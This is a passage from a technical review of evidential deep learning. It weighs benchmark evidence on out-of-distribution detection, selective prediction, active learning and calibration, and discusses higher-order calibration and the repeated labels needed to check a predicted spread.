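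The underlying network also affected the results. On a subset of the conditions, Wizgall and colleagues added the limit on stretching to the evidential network and retuned it. This roughly halved its prediction error and raised the correlation between its estimates and true epistemic uncertainty by 0.11. Strong weight decay, a more conventional way of restraining a network, raised the correlation by only 0.02. Three other single-network methods gained about as much from the limit on stretching, so the improvement isn't specific to the evidential output.

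The choice of standard had little effect on the ranking of methods. Wizgall and colleagues also scored the methods against the posterior variance alone and against the squared distance from the true function. The three rankings agreed closely, with a concordance of 0.93, where 1 means identical rankings. The prior mattered more for some methods. Tree-based methods, for example, ranked about four places higher when the true function was a sum of trees. None of these comparisons uses the reference distribution of Jürgens and colleagues, which could give a different ranking.

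It is less clear how far the results extend to large image classifiers. The networks of Wizgall and colleagues had at most four residual blocks and 21 inputs, and those of Jürgens and colleagues had one input. An image classifier must learn features from thousands of pixels, which could make the spread better or worse. Neither study tests networks that compute pseudo-counts from a density or networks trained on foreign inputs, though both designs let the evidence vary between inputs. For classification, the only direct comparison here between an evidential spread and a known reference is the single-input simulation.

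## Out-of-distribution detection and other downstream tests

Most of the published evidence for evidential methods comes from testing whether the uncertainty score is useful for OOD detection, selective prediction or active learning. In selective prediction, a classifier declines to answer on its most uncertain inputs, and researchers measure its accuracy on the rest. In active learning, researchers use the score to choose which unlabelled examples to label next, and measure how quickly the classifier improves.

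All three tasks depend only on how a score ranks the inputs. Suppose a ten-class classifier outputs S = 1,000 for every familiar photograph and S = 990 for every unfamiliar one. Its AUROC is a perfect 1. But its vacuity is 0.0100 for the familiar photographs and 0.0101 for the unfamiliar ones, so a user who read vacuity as an amount of uncertainty would conclude that the network had almost as much evidence about the unfamiliar photographs as about the familiar ones.

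Real networks behave similarly. When Shen and colleagues trained evidential networks on increasingly large samples, accuracy improved but the average mutual information on test data stayed almost constant, so it did not reflect the extra data. Yet the same family of methods can distinguish CIFAR-10 images from those in other datasets with an average AUROC of up to 0.94.

Selective prediction tests the spread even less. The usual score is total uncertainty, such as the entropy of the mean prediction or one minus its largest probability. Neither depends on S, so Dir(6, 3, 1) and Dir(60, 30, 10) get the same score, and the task measures the quality of the class probabilities.

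### Evidence far from the training data

Nothing in an unconstrained network forces the evidence to be low where there are no data. For example, a classifier with two classes and one input x, trained on points between −1 and 1, might have raw outputs of 3x and −3x. With the exponential-plus-one output function, S is 22 at x = 1, the edge of the data, and 8,105 at x = 3, far outside it.

ReLU networks can do the same because they are piecewise linear. Along any straight line leading away from the data, the last linear piece continues forever. If one class's raw output slopes upwards on that piece, its evidence grows without limit. If all the outputs slope downwards, the evidence falls to its minimum, as it should, but the loss doesn't determine which happens.

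Density-based networks can also fail because of their encoders. Shen and colleagues trained a Posterior Network with two features so they could plot them. Uncertainty was low around the training features and high elsewhere, as intended. But the encoder mapped out-of-distribution images to the same region as in-distribution ones, which made the two indistinguishable.

### The early results

The first papers reported clear successes on small images. Sensoy and colleagues trained one network on handwritten digits and tested it on letters, then trained another on five of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and tested it on the other five. On the unfamiliar classes, the evidential predictions had higher entropy than those of the other methods they tried. Malinin and Gales trained a Prior Network on CIFAR-10, with CIFAR-100 as the out-of-distribution training data. It detected house numbers and two other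 collections of photographs better than an ordinary network or dropout did.

Posterior Network followed in 2020 and needed no out-of-distribution images in training. Its tests included images with unscaled pixel values, 255 times too large, which are extreme versions of x = 3 in the example above. Posterior Network detected these images almost perfectly, whereas networks that output their parameters directly often gave them high confidence.

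In 2018, Sensoy and colleagues also claimed robustness to adversarial inputs, which are images that an attacker has changed slightly to mislead a network. Malinin and Gales made the same claim in their 2019 paper on reverse KL training.

Kopetzki, Charpentier and colleagues (2021) tested this more thoroughly in *Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation*. They attacked several Dirichlet networks to change either the predicted class or the uncertainty. Under attack, the uncertainty no longer reliably separated right answers from wrong ones or in-distribution images from out-of-distribution ones. It also did not reliably identify the attacked images. Training on attacked images helped only a little. Taking the median uncertainty over many noisy copies of an image helped much more, but it requires many passes through the network and so loses the speed of a single pass.

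### Evidential networks as energy-based detectors

Shen and colleagues offer an explanation of how evidential networks can detect foreign images without measuring ignorance. They compare them with a detector that Weitang Liu and colleagues proposed in 2020, which uses an ordinary classifier's free energy. If the raw output for class k is z_k, this is

E(x) = −ln Σ exp(z_k)

In an evidential network with exponential outputs, exp(z_k) is α_k. The free energy is therefore

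E(x) = −ln S

so low energy and high total evidence are the same thing. To make the energy a good detector, Liu's group add two terms to the log loss:

familiar images: τ · max(0, E − m_in)²

foreign images: τ · max(0, m_out − E)²

Here τ is a weight, and m_in and m_out are thresholds chosen by hand. Setting m_in = −ln T and m_out = −ln K gives the correspondence with a Prior Network. With ten classes and T = 100, the first term pushes S above 100 on familiar images and the second pushes it below 10 on unfamiliar ones. A Prior Network with the same T has targets of 110 and 10.

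The two losses differ in that the energy terms vanish once S is past its threshold, whereas the KL divergence penalizes S for overshooting its target. They also match closely only for methods that train on foreign images. Belief Matching uses none, so its loss has no counterpart to the second term, and the energy account alone can't explain why S is lower on foreign images.

Two experiments support the account. In the first, Shen and colleagues repeated their test on real photographs, again replacing the KL divergence with a squared difference. OOD detection worked about as well as with the KL divergence. The squared difference has no Bayesian justification, so the Dirichlet theory seems to contribute little to detection beyond supplying a target for S.

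In the second experiment, they trained networks on CIFAR-10 with λ set to 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 and averaged the AUROC over four out-of-distribution datasets. Smaller values of λ gave better detection.

The λ that gives the best detection also gives the least believable pseudo-counts, at 10,000 per label, which is a problem for anyone who wants to read S as an amount of data.

A possible reason is that a larger target makes S depend more on how strongly an image matches one class. With T = 10 and ten classes, the target for a familiar image is 11 for its own class and 1 for each of the others, so S = 20. If a foreign image produces a raw output half as large for its best-matching class and zero for the rest, S = 12.3. The other nine classes contribute 9 to both totals, and small variations in their outputs could hide the difference. With T = 10,000, S is 10,010 for the familiar image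 and 109 for the foreign one.

### Standard methods on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100

Shen and colleagues also compared six evidential methods, using the original code and recommended settings where available. The foreign images were house numbers, clothing, TinyImageNet (small photographs from 200 classes) and distorted copies of the familiar photographs. The table gives the AUROC for mutual information, averaged over these four sets. EDL is the method of Sensoy and colleagues, and Fisher-EDL is a later variant.

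| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Belief Matching | 0.94 | 0.71 |
| EDL | 0.93 | 0.67 |
| Posterior Network | 0.92 | 0.67 |
| Fisher-EDL | 0.90 | 0.68 |
| Prior Network, reverse KL | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Natural Posterior Network | 0.20 | 0.49 |

Training on out-of-distribution images gave no clear advantage. The Prior Network did much worse than the simpler methods on CIFAR-10 and only matched the best on CIFAR-100. Its CIFAR-100 version used TinyImageNet as the out-of-distribution training set, which should have helped on the one test of the four that used TinyImageNet, but its AUROC there was only 0.62, compared with 0.71 for Belief Matching.

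Part of the problem was batch normalisation, a common layer that rescales each feature using its average and spread over the current batch of images. Removing these layers improved the Prior Network's detection, probably because mixing familiar and foreign images in training distorts the averages that the layers later apply to familiar images alone. Shen and colleagues suggest that such differences in architecture explain why two other groups got much worse results from Prior Networks than the original paper did. The architecture therefore partly explains the low score in the table, although a method that fails with a standard layer is harder to use.

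Density models did not help either. Posterior Network was slightly worse than Belief Matching on both datasets. Natural Posterior Network scored 0.20 on CIFAR-10, far below chance, which means it ranked foreign images as less uncertain than familiar ones about 80% of the time. Hofman and colleagues later got 0.22 and 0.26 from the same method on other foreign sets, so this was not a single bad run.

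Using differential entropy instead of mutual information as the score raised Natural Posterior Network's average on CIFAR-10 from 0.20 to 0.63, while for the other methods the switch changed the average by less than 0.04. Differential entropy, unlike mutual information, also reflects how evenly the mean spreads probability over the classes, so the network apparently gave out-of-distribution images more total evidence but spread it more evenly.

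The six methods performed more similarly in selective prediction. The entropy of the mean separated wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.90 on CIFAR-10 and 0.81 to 0.86 on CIFAR-100. This score doesn't use S, so the similarity shows that the methods produce class probabilities of similar quality.

### The ImageNet benchmark

The comparison above doesn't include an ordinary network, so it can't show whether the evidential output is an improvement. The November 2026 benchmark by Hofman and colleagues includes one, along with ensembles and about 20 other methods. One co-author, Hüllermeier, is a leading theoretical critic of evidential methods, so the benchmark isn't entirely neutral, but it doesn't promote a method of its own and its code is public.

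The main test uses ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, and ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer image classifier. The "near" foreign images, which resemble ImageNet's in content, come from two sets. SSB-hard contains classes that are easily confused with the familiar ones, and NINCO contains 5,879 images that people checked individually to make sure that none showed a familiar class. The "far" sets contain textures and photographs of wild species.

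The benchmark measures selective prediction by the area under the curve of accuracy on the remaining images against the share of images rejected. EDL and Posterior Network both use vacuity as their epistemic score.

| Method | Selective prediction | Near OOD | Far OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single ordinary network | 0.927 | 0.777 | 0.779 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.935 | 0.783 | 0.820 |
| EDL | 0.907 | 0.735 | 0.743 |
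| Posterior Network | 0.879 | 0.547 | 0.564 |

Both evidential methods did worse than the single network on all three measures. Of the 24 entries, EDL came 18th in both selective prediction and near-OOD detection, and 19th in far-OOD detection. Posterior Network came last in both kinds of detection, scoring not far above chance.

The differences were smaller on CIFAR-10, where the near set was CIFAR-100 and the far sets were digits, house numbers, textures and scenes. EDL scored 0.861 on near images and 0.890 on far ones, and Posterior Network scored 0.837 and 0.887. Both scored below the single ordinary network, at 0.872 and 0.912, and the ensemble, at 0.901 and 0.928.

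The ensemble's advantage requires much more computation. An ImageNet ensemble took about 25 hours to train, compared with about 3 for a single model, and each prediction requires running ten networks. Evidential methods are meant to avoid this extra computation, so comparing them with a single network matters more than comparing them with an ensemble.

In active learning, the classifier started with a small labelled set, and in each round more examples were chosen for labelling using the score. The table gives accuracy averaged over the rounds. The benchmark used CIFAR-10 and two numerical tabular datasets, one describing handwritten letters and one synthetic. "Margin" means choosing the examples whose two most probable classes are closest in probability, and the methods in the last three rows choose by epistemic uncertainty.

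| Method | Letters | Synthetic | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, random choice | 0.934 | 0.875 | 0.794 |
| Ordinary network, margin | 0.959 | 0.890 | 0.815 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.960 | 0.783 | 0.843 |
| EDL | 0.177 | 0.606 | 0.622 |
| Posterior Network | 0.880 | 0.390 | 0.795 |

The EDL network evidently failed to learn the letters task. It scored 17.7%, while guessing among 26 letters would give about 4%. An ordinary network trained on randomly chosen examples reached 93%, so a poor choice of examples can't be the only cause of EDL's low score. Two non-evidential methods did about as badly, with scores of 0.157 and 0.202, so the training settings may explain the failure more than the evidential output does.

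Active learning is a poor test of epistemic uncertainty. Total uncertainty usually did better than epistemic uncertainty on the tabular datasets and about as well on CIFAR-10. The ensemble's lead on CIFAR-10 came mostly from its accuracy, since an ensemble trained on randomly chosen examples already matched an ordinary network that used margin sampling.

### Why papers that propose a method report better results

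Evidential methods still do well in many papers, including recent ones, but the independent benchmark places them near the bottom. Both results can be right, because the papers' tests differ from the benchmark's in several ways that favour new methods.

The number of classes is one factor in how well EDL detects out-of-distribution inputs. In the comparison by Shen and colleagues, EDL's average AUROC dropped from 0.93 with ten classes to 0.67 with a hundred. Every class has at least one count, which limits vacuity when a prediction is confident, and this may contribute to the drop. Vacuity reaches that limit when all the evidence goes to one class. It then ranks images exactly as the network's ordinary confidence does, so it adds nothing as a detector. Confident predictions among 1,000 classes are close to this case, which would explain why EDL on ImageNet performs like a slightly worse ordinary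 classifier.

The choice of baseline matters just as much. An evidential method's AUROC of 0.89 on CIFAR-10 is unimpressive when an ordinary network gets 0.91 on the same images. Beating a weak baseline, or other evidential methods, doesn't show that the second-order output helped.

The benchmark's hyperparameter settings probably put evidential methods at a disadvantage. Hofman and colleagues generally took each method's settings from the paper that introduced it, whereas a method's inventors usually tune it to the dataset they test on. For EDL, the final weight of the KL penalty was 1 on CIFAR-10 and 0.01 on ImageNet. In the λ sweep, detection was best at 0.0001, but the values aren't directly comparable because the methods in the sweep penalise evidence for the right class and EDL's original loss does not.

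The ImageNet networks also started from the weights of an ordinary trained classifier and then trained for only 20 passes through the data, which favors methods that resemble an ordinary classifier. Posterior Network has to compress the features to 16 numbers and fit a separate density for each of 1,000 classes, so a careful user could probably get a higher score from it. On CIFAR-10, the networks trained from scratch for 200 passes, and both evidential methods still scored below the ordinary classifier.

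The choice of score can change results too. Hofman and colleagues recomputed the ensemble's CIFAR-10 detection results using a measure of epistemic uncertainty based on whether the members choose the same class. The AUROC against CIFAR-100 fell from 0.90 to 0.80, because members often agree on the class of out-of-distribution images as well. Researchers who use the best score for their own method and a merely convenient one for its rivals can create a gap of this size. Hofman and colleagues did not recompute the results for EDL or Posterior Network.

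The choice of foreign images can affect the results even more. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (Ray, 2026) proposes a detector for CIFAR-10 that measures distances between features and passes them to a small calibration network. The detector isn't evidential, but EDL is among its baselines. The calibration network trains on 5,000 images of house numbers, and one of the three tests uses the other 21,032 images from the same set. The detector's best version averages 0.948, compared with 0.883 for an ensemble of five that had no such training. Using separate images for the test means the network can't have memorised them, but it has still been trained to recognise one kind of foreign input in the tests. A Prior Network can gain the same advantage if its foreign training images resemble those in the test.

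These concerns also apply to Shen and colleagues, whose paper proposes a new method that ranks at or near the top in its own comparisons. Their results for the older methods are more useful for comparing those methods with each other than for judging how well each would do at its best.

### The case for a useful heuristic

Meinert and colleagues accept that evidential learning does not measure epistemic uncertainty exactly, but recommend treating it as a heuristic that gives a reasonable proxy. The theorems do not refute this more modest defence, because a score can be useful without being the optimum of any sensible loss, but the defence has to rest on how well the score performs.

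For image classification, EDL's performance is not strong enough to recommend it. Its AUROC of 0.74 on ImageNet is well above chance, but an ordinary network gets 0.78 with the same compute. Deep Deterministic Uncertainty, another method in the benchmark, trains a lightly modified classifier and then fits a Gaussian to the features of each class. It also needs only one pass per prediction, and it beats EDL on five of the six ImageNet and CIFAR-10 scores, all except near OOD detection on ImageNet.

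The defence is more persuasive where no cheap alternative exists. Ramirez Milian and Oosterhuis (2026), in *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model*, apply the idea to search results and recommendations. Their starting point is a standard model in which the probability of a click is the product of two unknowns:

P(click) = θ · ζ

θ is the chance that a user looks at that position on the page, and ζ is the chance that the item appeals to someone who looks. A click rate of 10% could mean θ = 0.2 and ζ = 0.5, or the reverse, so it would help to know how uncertain each factor is. Nearly all existing click models give only point estimates. The one earlier Bayesian model they found stores a separate estimate for each item and can't handle new ones.

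Their model gives each unknown a Beta distribution. It stores the parameters for positions in a table and uses a neural network to predict the parameters for items from the items' features. Training maximises the probability of the recorded clicks, averaged over the Beta distributions.

Ramirez Milian and Oosterhuis show that this objective has the familiar flaw of rewarding too much certainty. Suppose users always look at the position, and an item gets 3 clicks in 10 displays. Starting from a flat prior, the correct posterior for ζ is Beta(4, 8), which gives this result a probability of 0.195. A point mass at 0.3 gives it a higher probability, 0.267, so training pushes the model towards complete certainty after only ten displays. Ramirez Milian and Oosterhuis acknowledge this and cite the heuristic defence in reply.

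Their experiments indicate that the trained model nevertheless captures epistemic uncertainty on unseen data, while a model that fits the same distributions with more standard training learns nothing meaningful. This supports their training method, but the experiments compare two ways of fitting the same outputs, so they can't show that an ensemble would do worse.

A useful spread is also more likely here than for photographs with one label each. The point-mass argument assumes that the model can choose a separate Beta distribution for every item, but a network must give items with the same features the same distribution, even if their click rates differ. Because each item has many displays, the best-fitting spread reflects how much these rates vary, as it does for overdispersed counts. This is close to what the user wants to know about a new item, whose own rate is still unknown but can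 be learned by showing the item to people.

The spread would still not behave like a count of evidence, because if the features stay the same, the network gives an item the same distribution after a thousand displays as before the first.

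## Calibration of the prediction and of its spread

Ordinary calibration tests check only a network's mean prediction, and ordinary labels are enough to run them. To check the spread, researchers have to decide which quantity the spread should match and then collect data that measure it.

### How the penalty shifts the mean

With λ = 0.01 and true probabilities of (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), the ideal output is Dir(71, 21, 11), as derived earlier. Its mean for class 1 is 71/103, or 0.689 instead of 0.70, because the penalty pulls the mean towards equal probabilities. In general,

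m_k = (1 + T·p*_k) / (K + T)

The shift is small here, but it grows with λ and with the number of classes. At λ = 0.1, class 1 gets a probability of 8/13, or 0.62. With 100 classes and λ = 0.01, if a photograph always has the same label, that label gets a probability of only about a half, as in Jøsang's example. At λ = 0.0001, the label gets 0.99. Subtracting the prior's count of one per class would undo the shift, since (71 − 1)/(103 − 3) = 0.70, but only if the network reaches the optimum.

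A network that memorises its training labels is too confident instead. Carlotti, Gligić and Farahi (2026), in *Density-Informed Pseudo-Counts for Calibrated Evidential Deep Learning*, show that it learns the best output for each label separately, which is Dir(101, 1, 1) with three classes and λ = 0.01. It then gives the label a probability of 98%, even if photographs of that kind have this label only 70% of the time. We therefore can't tell from theory alone whether an evidential classifier will be too confident or too cautious.

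### Measured calibration of evidential classifiers

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error. The tester sorts predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of predictions. A network that is always 90% confident and right 80% of the time has an expected calibration error of 10 percentage points. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* warns that the result depends on the choice of bins and can hide subtle failures.

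Several recent tests use language models that answer multiple-choice questions, with the options as classes. IB-EDL is one evidential method for these models. According to *Rethinking Vacuity for OOD Detection in Evidential Deep Learning* (2026), it penalizes the amount of information that the model's internal representation retains, to counter the overconfidence that the original evidential loss can cause.

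*Advancing the Calibration-Compute Frontier of LLM Classifiers via Asymmetric Duos* (Akturk, Sahin and colleagues, 2026) compares IB-EDL with ordinary fine-tuning (further training on a specific task) of Qwen2-7B, a seven-billion-parameter language model. It also tests temperature scaling, which divides all the raw outputs by one number chosen on held-out examples. The table gives the calibration error in percentage points, averaged over five runs.

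| Question set | Ordinary | Ordinary, temperature-scaled | Ensemble of two | IB-EDL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 13.1 | 4.4 | 10.1 | 4.9 |
| ARC-Easy | 4.7 | 1.5 | 3.8 | 3.9 |
| CommonsenseQA | 14.4 | 3.5 | 10.4 | 5.6 |
| OpenBookQA | 9.6 | 4.1 | 7.1 | 9.4 |
| RACE | 5.6 | 2.7 | 5.2 | 3.8 |
| SciQ | 4.8 | 3.1 | 4.1 | 2.9 |

IB-EDL was better calibrated than ordinary fine-tuning on all six sets, though only barely on OpenBookQA. Temperature scaling beat it on five, and on SciQ the two differed by less than the variation between runs. When Akturk and colleagues applied temperature scaling to IB-EDL as well, its log loss changed by at most 0.014. The evidential loss apparently makes the mean predictions less extreme during training. Temperature scaling does much the same after training, with almost no extra computation.

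Evidential fine-tuning can also reduce accuracy. In *Evidential Transformation Network*, Chun, Park and colleagues (2026) adapted Llama-3.1-8B models that had already learned each task, using the smaller validation sets. With an evidential loss, accuracy was 84.9% on RACE and 80.3% on OpenBookQA, compared with 89.5% and 87.1% with the ordinary loss. IB-EDL scored 86.0% and 81.6%. IB-EDL reduced accuracy very little in the Qwen2 tests, so the small adaptation sets probably explain part of the drop.

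Chun and colleagues measured how well each score ranks right answers above wrong ones, which is not calibration, but their results bear on the spread. For the model with the evidential loss, ranking answers by the largest mean probability gave an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.917 on RACE and 0.856 on OpenBookQA. Ranking them by total evidence gave 0.879 and 0.767, so the largest mean probability was the better guide to which answers to trust on both datasets.

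### Interval coverage in regression

For a real-valued target, a 90% interval should contain the target about 90% of the time. In *Uncertainty quantification in neural network-based glucose prediction for diabetes*, Tan and McBeth (2026) tested this on blood glucose forecasts for 25 people with type 1 diabetes. They gave three kinds of network Normal-Inverse-Gamma outputs and compared them with dropout versions of the same networks. For forecasts 30 minutes ahead, the average gap between stated and actual coverage was 3 to 5 percentage points for the evidential networks and 7 to 10 for the dropout versions.

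This is a good result for the evidential intervals, but dropout was a weak baseline because its intervals came only from the variation between repeated predictions and left out the noise in glucose itself. An ordinary network that outputs a mean and a variance would have been a fairer comparison.

Good coverage also doesn't validate the epistemic part, because the intervals come from the Student-t distribution, which is the same for any split between noise and ignorance. Tan and McBeth criticise an earlier glucose model for building its intervals from the epistemic variance alone. At ν = 3, such an interval is half as wide as it should be.

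Coverage is also an average over cases. If half the forecasts are for nights and half for mealtimes, a 90% interval could cover 99% of the first and 81% of the second and still average 90%. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, note that applied papers sometimes mistakenly apply average coverage to individual cases.

*ConfEviSurrogate* (2025) points out that evidential intervals have no guarantee of coverage for a finite sample. Conformal prediction can add one. For example, with 99 held-out examples, the user calculates how much each interval must widen or narrow to just reach its target, then applies the 90th smallest adjustment to every new interval. If a new case comes from the same source, its required adjustment is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks, so the adjusted interval covers it at least 90% of the time. This corrects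 the total width but does not change the split between noise and ignorance.

### Why checking the spread takes repeated labels

Two hypothetical groups of inputs have yes-or-no labels. Every input in group A has a 0.5 chance of a positive label. In group B, half the inputs have a 0.1 chance and half have a 0.9 chance.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Positive labels, one per input | 50% | 50% |
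| Two labels for the same input agree | 50% | 82% |
| Variance of the true probability | 0 | 0.16 |

Suppose every input in one group has a 0.5 probability of a positive label, while the probabilities in a second group vary around an average of 0.5. A network that can't tell the inputs within each group apart predicts 0.5 for all of them. With one label per input, the labels have the same distribution in both groups, however many inputs there are. This is why no loss on single labels can reward a predicted spread for matching the real variation in the probabilities, and why no test on single labels can check whether it does.

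A second label separates the groups. Two independent labels for an input with probability p agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is 0.5 in group A and 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82 in group B. For any group with mean m,

P(agree) = 1 − 2m(1 − m) + 2·Var(p)

so the agreement rate reveals the variance. A thousand pairs are enough to estimate it with a standard error of about 0.008.

An evidential network trained on single labels can't match both groups. With λ = 0.01, the ideal output for a network that can't separate the inputs is Beta(51, 51) for both groups, which implies that two labels agree 50.5% of the time. That rate is nearly right for A but far too low for B. The Beta distribution with the right variance for B is about Beta(0.28, 0.28), which a network can't output if its Beta parameters must be at least one. The widest distribution such a network can output is Beta(1, 1), which implies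 only 67% agreement.

*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that sees an X-ray and predicts a 50% chance that the bone needs a cast. A second doctor's opinion on each scan would show whether the scans are ambiguous or whether the model is mixing clear cases of both kinds. The second doctor must judge independently, because one who has read the first doctor's notes would agree too often. For some outcomes, such as whether a patient recovers, a second label can't exist because the outcome happens only once.

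### Higher-order calibration

Ahdritz and colleagues formalize this idea by grouping all the inputs that receive the same second-order distribution. They call the network higher-order calibrated if, in every group, that distribution equals the distribution of the inputs' true class probabilities. The correct output is then a point mass at 0.5 for group A, and a distribution with half its mass at 0.1 and half at 0.9 for group B.

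They prove that, for a network with this property, the mean entropy of its plausible predictions equals the average entropy of the true probabilities in the group, so the aleatoric part is right on average. The rest of the predictive entropy is the mutual information, the epistemic part, which measures how far the true probabilities lie from the group's mean. In nats, the aleatoric and epistemic parts are 0.69 and 0 for group A, and 0.33 and 0.37 for group B. The theorem makes no assumptions about the data, which is unusual in this field.

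The guarantee applies to the group, not to each input in it. If half the inputs in a group have a 50% chance of a positive label and the other half have certain labels, the aleatoric estimate is 0.35, which is wrong for every input.

Even a perfectly trained evidential network fails this standard. It outputs Dir(71, 21, 11) only where the true probabilities are exactly (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), so they don't vary across the inputs that receive this output, and the correct spread is zero. Lowering λ makes the mismatch negligible only by shrinking the predicted spread almost to zero.

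Nobody observes the true probabilities directly, so Ahdritz and colleagues also define a version of higher-order calibration that uses k labels per input. It requires the predicted distribution of each class's share of the k labels to match the observed one. With k = 1, this is ordinary calibration. With k = 2, it determines the mean and variance of the true probabilities in a yes-or-no task, which is enough for the variance-based split. An accurate entropy-based split requires more labels. The gap to the full version shrinks in proportion to 1/√k.

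A simple way to satisfy the definition is to take an ordinary classifier, group inputs by its predictions, and record the distribution of vote shares in each group. That distribution is then the output for any new input in the group. The amount of data required grows quickly with the number of classes and labels per input. To get within 0.1 of the right distribution with 95% confidence, their bound requires about 1,000 inputs per group for two classes and two labels per input, about 8,200 for ten classes and two labels, and about 13 million for ten classes and ten labels. These are worst-case figures, and far fewer inputs may be enough on real data.

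The test used CIFAR-10H, whose photographs have at least 50 votes each. An ordinary network sorted the photographs into 100 groups by predicted class and confidence, and half the photographs supplied the vote shares. On the other half, the error in the aleatoric estimate fell with more votes per photograph, and using more than two gave a clear improvement. The photographs with the highest epistemic share mostly showed objects from odd angles or in tight crops, which people could still identify easily. Repeated labels can therefore separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty in a meaningful way, at least for coarse groups, but this separation came from the votes, not from an evidential output.

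### How many pairs of labels a test needs

Most networks output continuous numbers, so two inputs rarely receive exactly the same distribution, and each group in the definition may contain only one input. Ciosek, Rafiee and colleagues (2026) show in *The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration* that without extra structure, the error in measuring calibration is not guaranteed to shrink to zero as the amount of data grows.

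They study yes-or-no labels and a network that outputs a mean m and a variance σ². Their second-order calibration error adds two gaps:

E|E[p | output] − m| + E|E[p² | output] − (m² + σ²)|

where p is an input's true probability. The second gap needs pairs of labels, because the chance that both are positive is p². In group B this happens 41% of the time, and 0.41 − 0.5² gives the variance of 0.16.

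They solve this by adding a little random noise to the network's two outputs. The noise blends inputs with similar outputs, which makes the two conditional averages very smooth, so low-degree polynomials fit them well. With n pairs of labels, the measurement error then shrinks roughly as 1/√n. They also prove that no method can do better in the worst case, apart from logarithmic factors, which is what "minimax" refers to.

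Halving the measurement error takes about four times as many pairs, the same rate as for checking the mean, but it can take sixteen times as many if the outputs are sorted into ever finer bins. The main obstacle is therefore getting second labels at all. The guarantee covers only the network with noise added, so users have to deploy that version.

The same polynomials can correct a bad spread. In a simulation, Ciosek and colleagues trained 20 networks on the same 24 examples and used their disagreement as σ². The correction raised the correlation between σ² and the true variance from 0.10 to 0.74 and reduced the calibration error from 0.37 to 0.04. But it used 20,000 pairs of labels, which would have been enough to train much better networks.

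A second simulation shows why the size of the spread matters as well as the ranking. In it, a clinic can refer borderline patients to specialists at a cost. Some of these patients are truly ambiguous, and others have a hidden subtype that makes their outcome fairly predictable. The uncorrected variance ranked the two kinds correctly, so AUROC would not have revealed a problem. But the variance was too small, and at a moderate threshold for expected benefit the clinic referred nobody from the group that would have gained.

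The correction would work on evidential outputs too, but their experiments used ensembles and scores constructed for the purpose.

### Hoarau's "epistemic calibration"

*Can We Trust Our Models?* (Hoarau, 2026) proposes a criterion that needs only one label per input. A model is "epistemically calibrated" if, for every second-order distribution it predicts, the share of positive labels among inputs with that distribution equals the distribution's mean.

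Hoarau restates this in terms of the spread. Draw a prediction p from the distribution. Its expected squared distance from r should equal the distribution's variance, and the proposed error measure is the average absolute difference between the two. But expanding the square gives

E[(r − p)²] − Var(p) = (r − m)²

and the variance cancels. If r = 0.6 and m = 0.5, the error is 0.01 for Beta(1, 1) and also for Beta(1000, 1000). Any spread passes as long as the mean is right, so the measure can't support Hoarau's claim that it tests whether the reported uncertainty is the right size.

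The criterion is still stricter than ordinary calibration. Suppose a model predicts 75% for two equally large groups, and the events happen 85% of the time in the group with a narrow spread and 65% of the time in the group with a wide spread. The average is 75%, so the model passes the ordinary test but fails Hoarau's.

Hoarau's main theorem, which follows from the definition, is that once a model is epistemically calibrated, the spread gives no information about the outcome beyond what the mean gives. This is a good property for someone who cares only about the next outcome. In the example, the model should predict 85% and 65%, and the spread would then add no information. Hullman and colleagues make a related point about ordinary calibration, which lets people weigh errors by how much each kind matters to them when a decision depends only on the prediction.

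Many users want the spread for other purposes. In OOD detection, they want it to warn them that the mean may be wrong, and that warning is useful only where the model violates this property. Others want to know whether a second opinion would help. Groups A and B can both satisfy the property with a mean of 0.5, yet a second opinion is far more informative about the cases in B. I think epistemic calibration is worth having, but I would treat it as a property of the mean.

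Hoarau tested Bayesian logistic regression, a Bayesian network, deep ensembles, random forests and two dropout-like methods, plus three density or distance methods for illustration. None was an evidential network. On yes-or-no versions of CIFAR-10, the random forest was the worst of the first six, with an error of about 0.04. Taken literally, that error means its predictions were typically off by 20 percentage points, while its ordinary calibration error was at most 4 points.

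The estimation method may explain the gap. It sorts inputs into 100 clusters and averages each tree's predictions within a cluster. This averaging removes some of the disagreement between trees, which the formula then counts as error.

### Variation within a group and scarce data

Higher-order calibration compares the spread with differences between inputs that a network treats alike. Those differences are not the same as ignorance from having too few examples. Suppose a network simply outputs the share of positive labels that it saw in each group:

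| Case | Variance of true probabilities | Variance across fresh training sets |
|---|---|---|
| Group A, 4 training examples | 0 | 0.0625 |
| Group B, 1,000,000 training examples | 0.16 | 0.00000025 |

In the first row, the network is trained on only four examples, and a different four could easily have led it to predict 0.25 or 0.75. If it outputs 0.5, higher-order calibration still requires a spread of zero. In the second row, the network's estimate of the group's average is almost exact, but higher-order calibration requires a large spread because the network can't separate the cases with probability 0.1 from those with probability 0.9. The reference distribution of Jürgens and colleagues corresponds to the last column, so a method could match it and fail higher-order calibration, or the reverse.

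The two can coincide when each case has its own data. Suppose thousands of coins have biases spread evenly between 0 and 1, and each is tossed four times. Among the coins that land heads three times, the true biases follow Beta(4, 2), which is also the Bayesian answer for the first coin at the start. But an image classifier's predictions all depend on one training set, so an unlucky sample can shift the predictions for a whole group of images in the same direction.

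Variation within a group can also occur because the network has seen too few examples to learn which inputs differ, and more data would then reduce the spread. Repeated labels can't show whether the remedy is more data, a larger network or better features.

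## Attempts to repair the spread, and how they test

Nothing in the standard losses makes a network's spread match what the data support. Researchers have tried several repairs, but a repair can make the spread meaningful only if it changes where the spread comes from. Distillation copies the spread of a population of trained networks, and one mapping system stores evidence at the place where a robot collected it. Other repairs still train one network on single labels, but give it a more flexible distribution or replace probability with a different measure of uncertainty.

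### Distilling many networks into one

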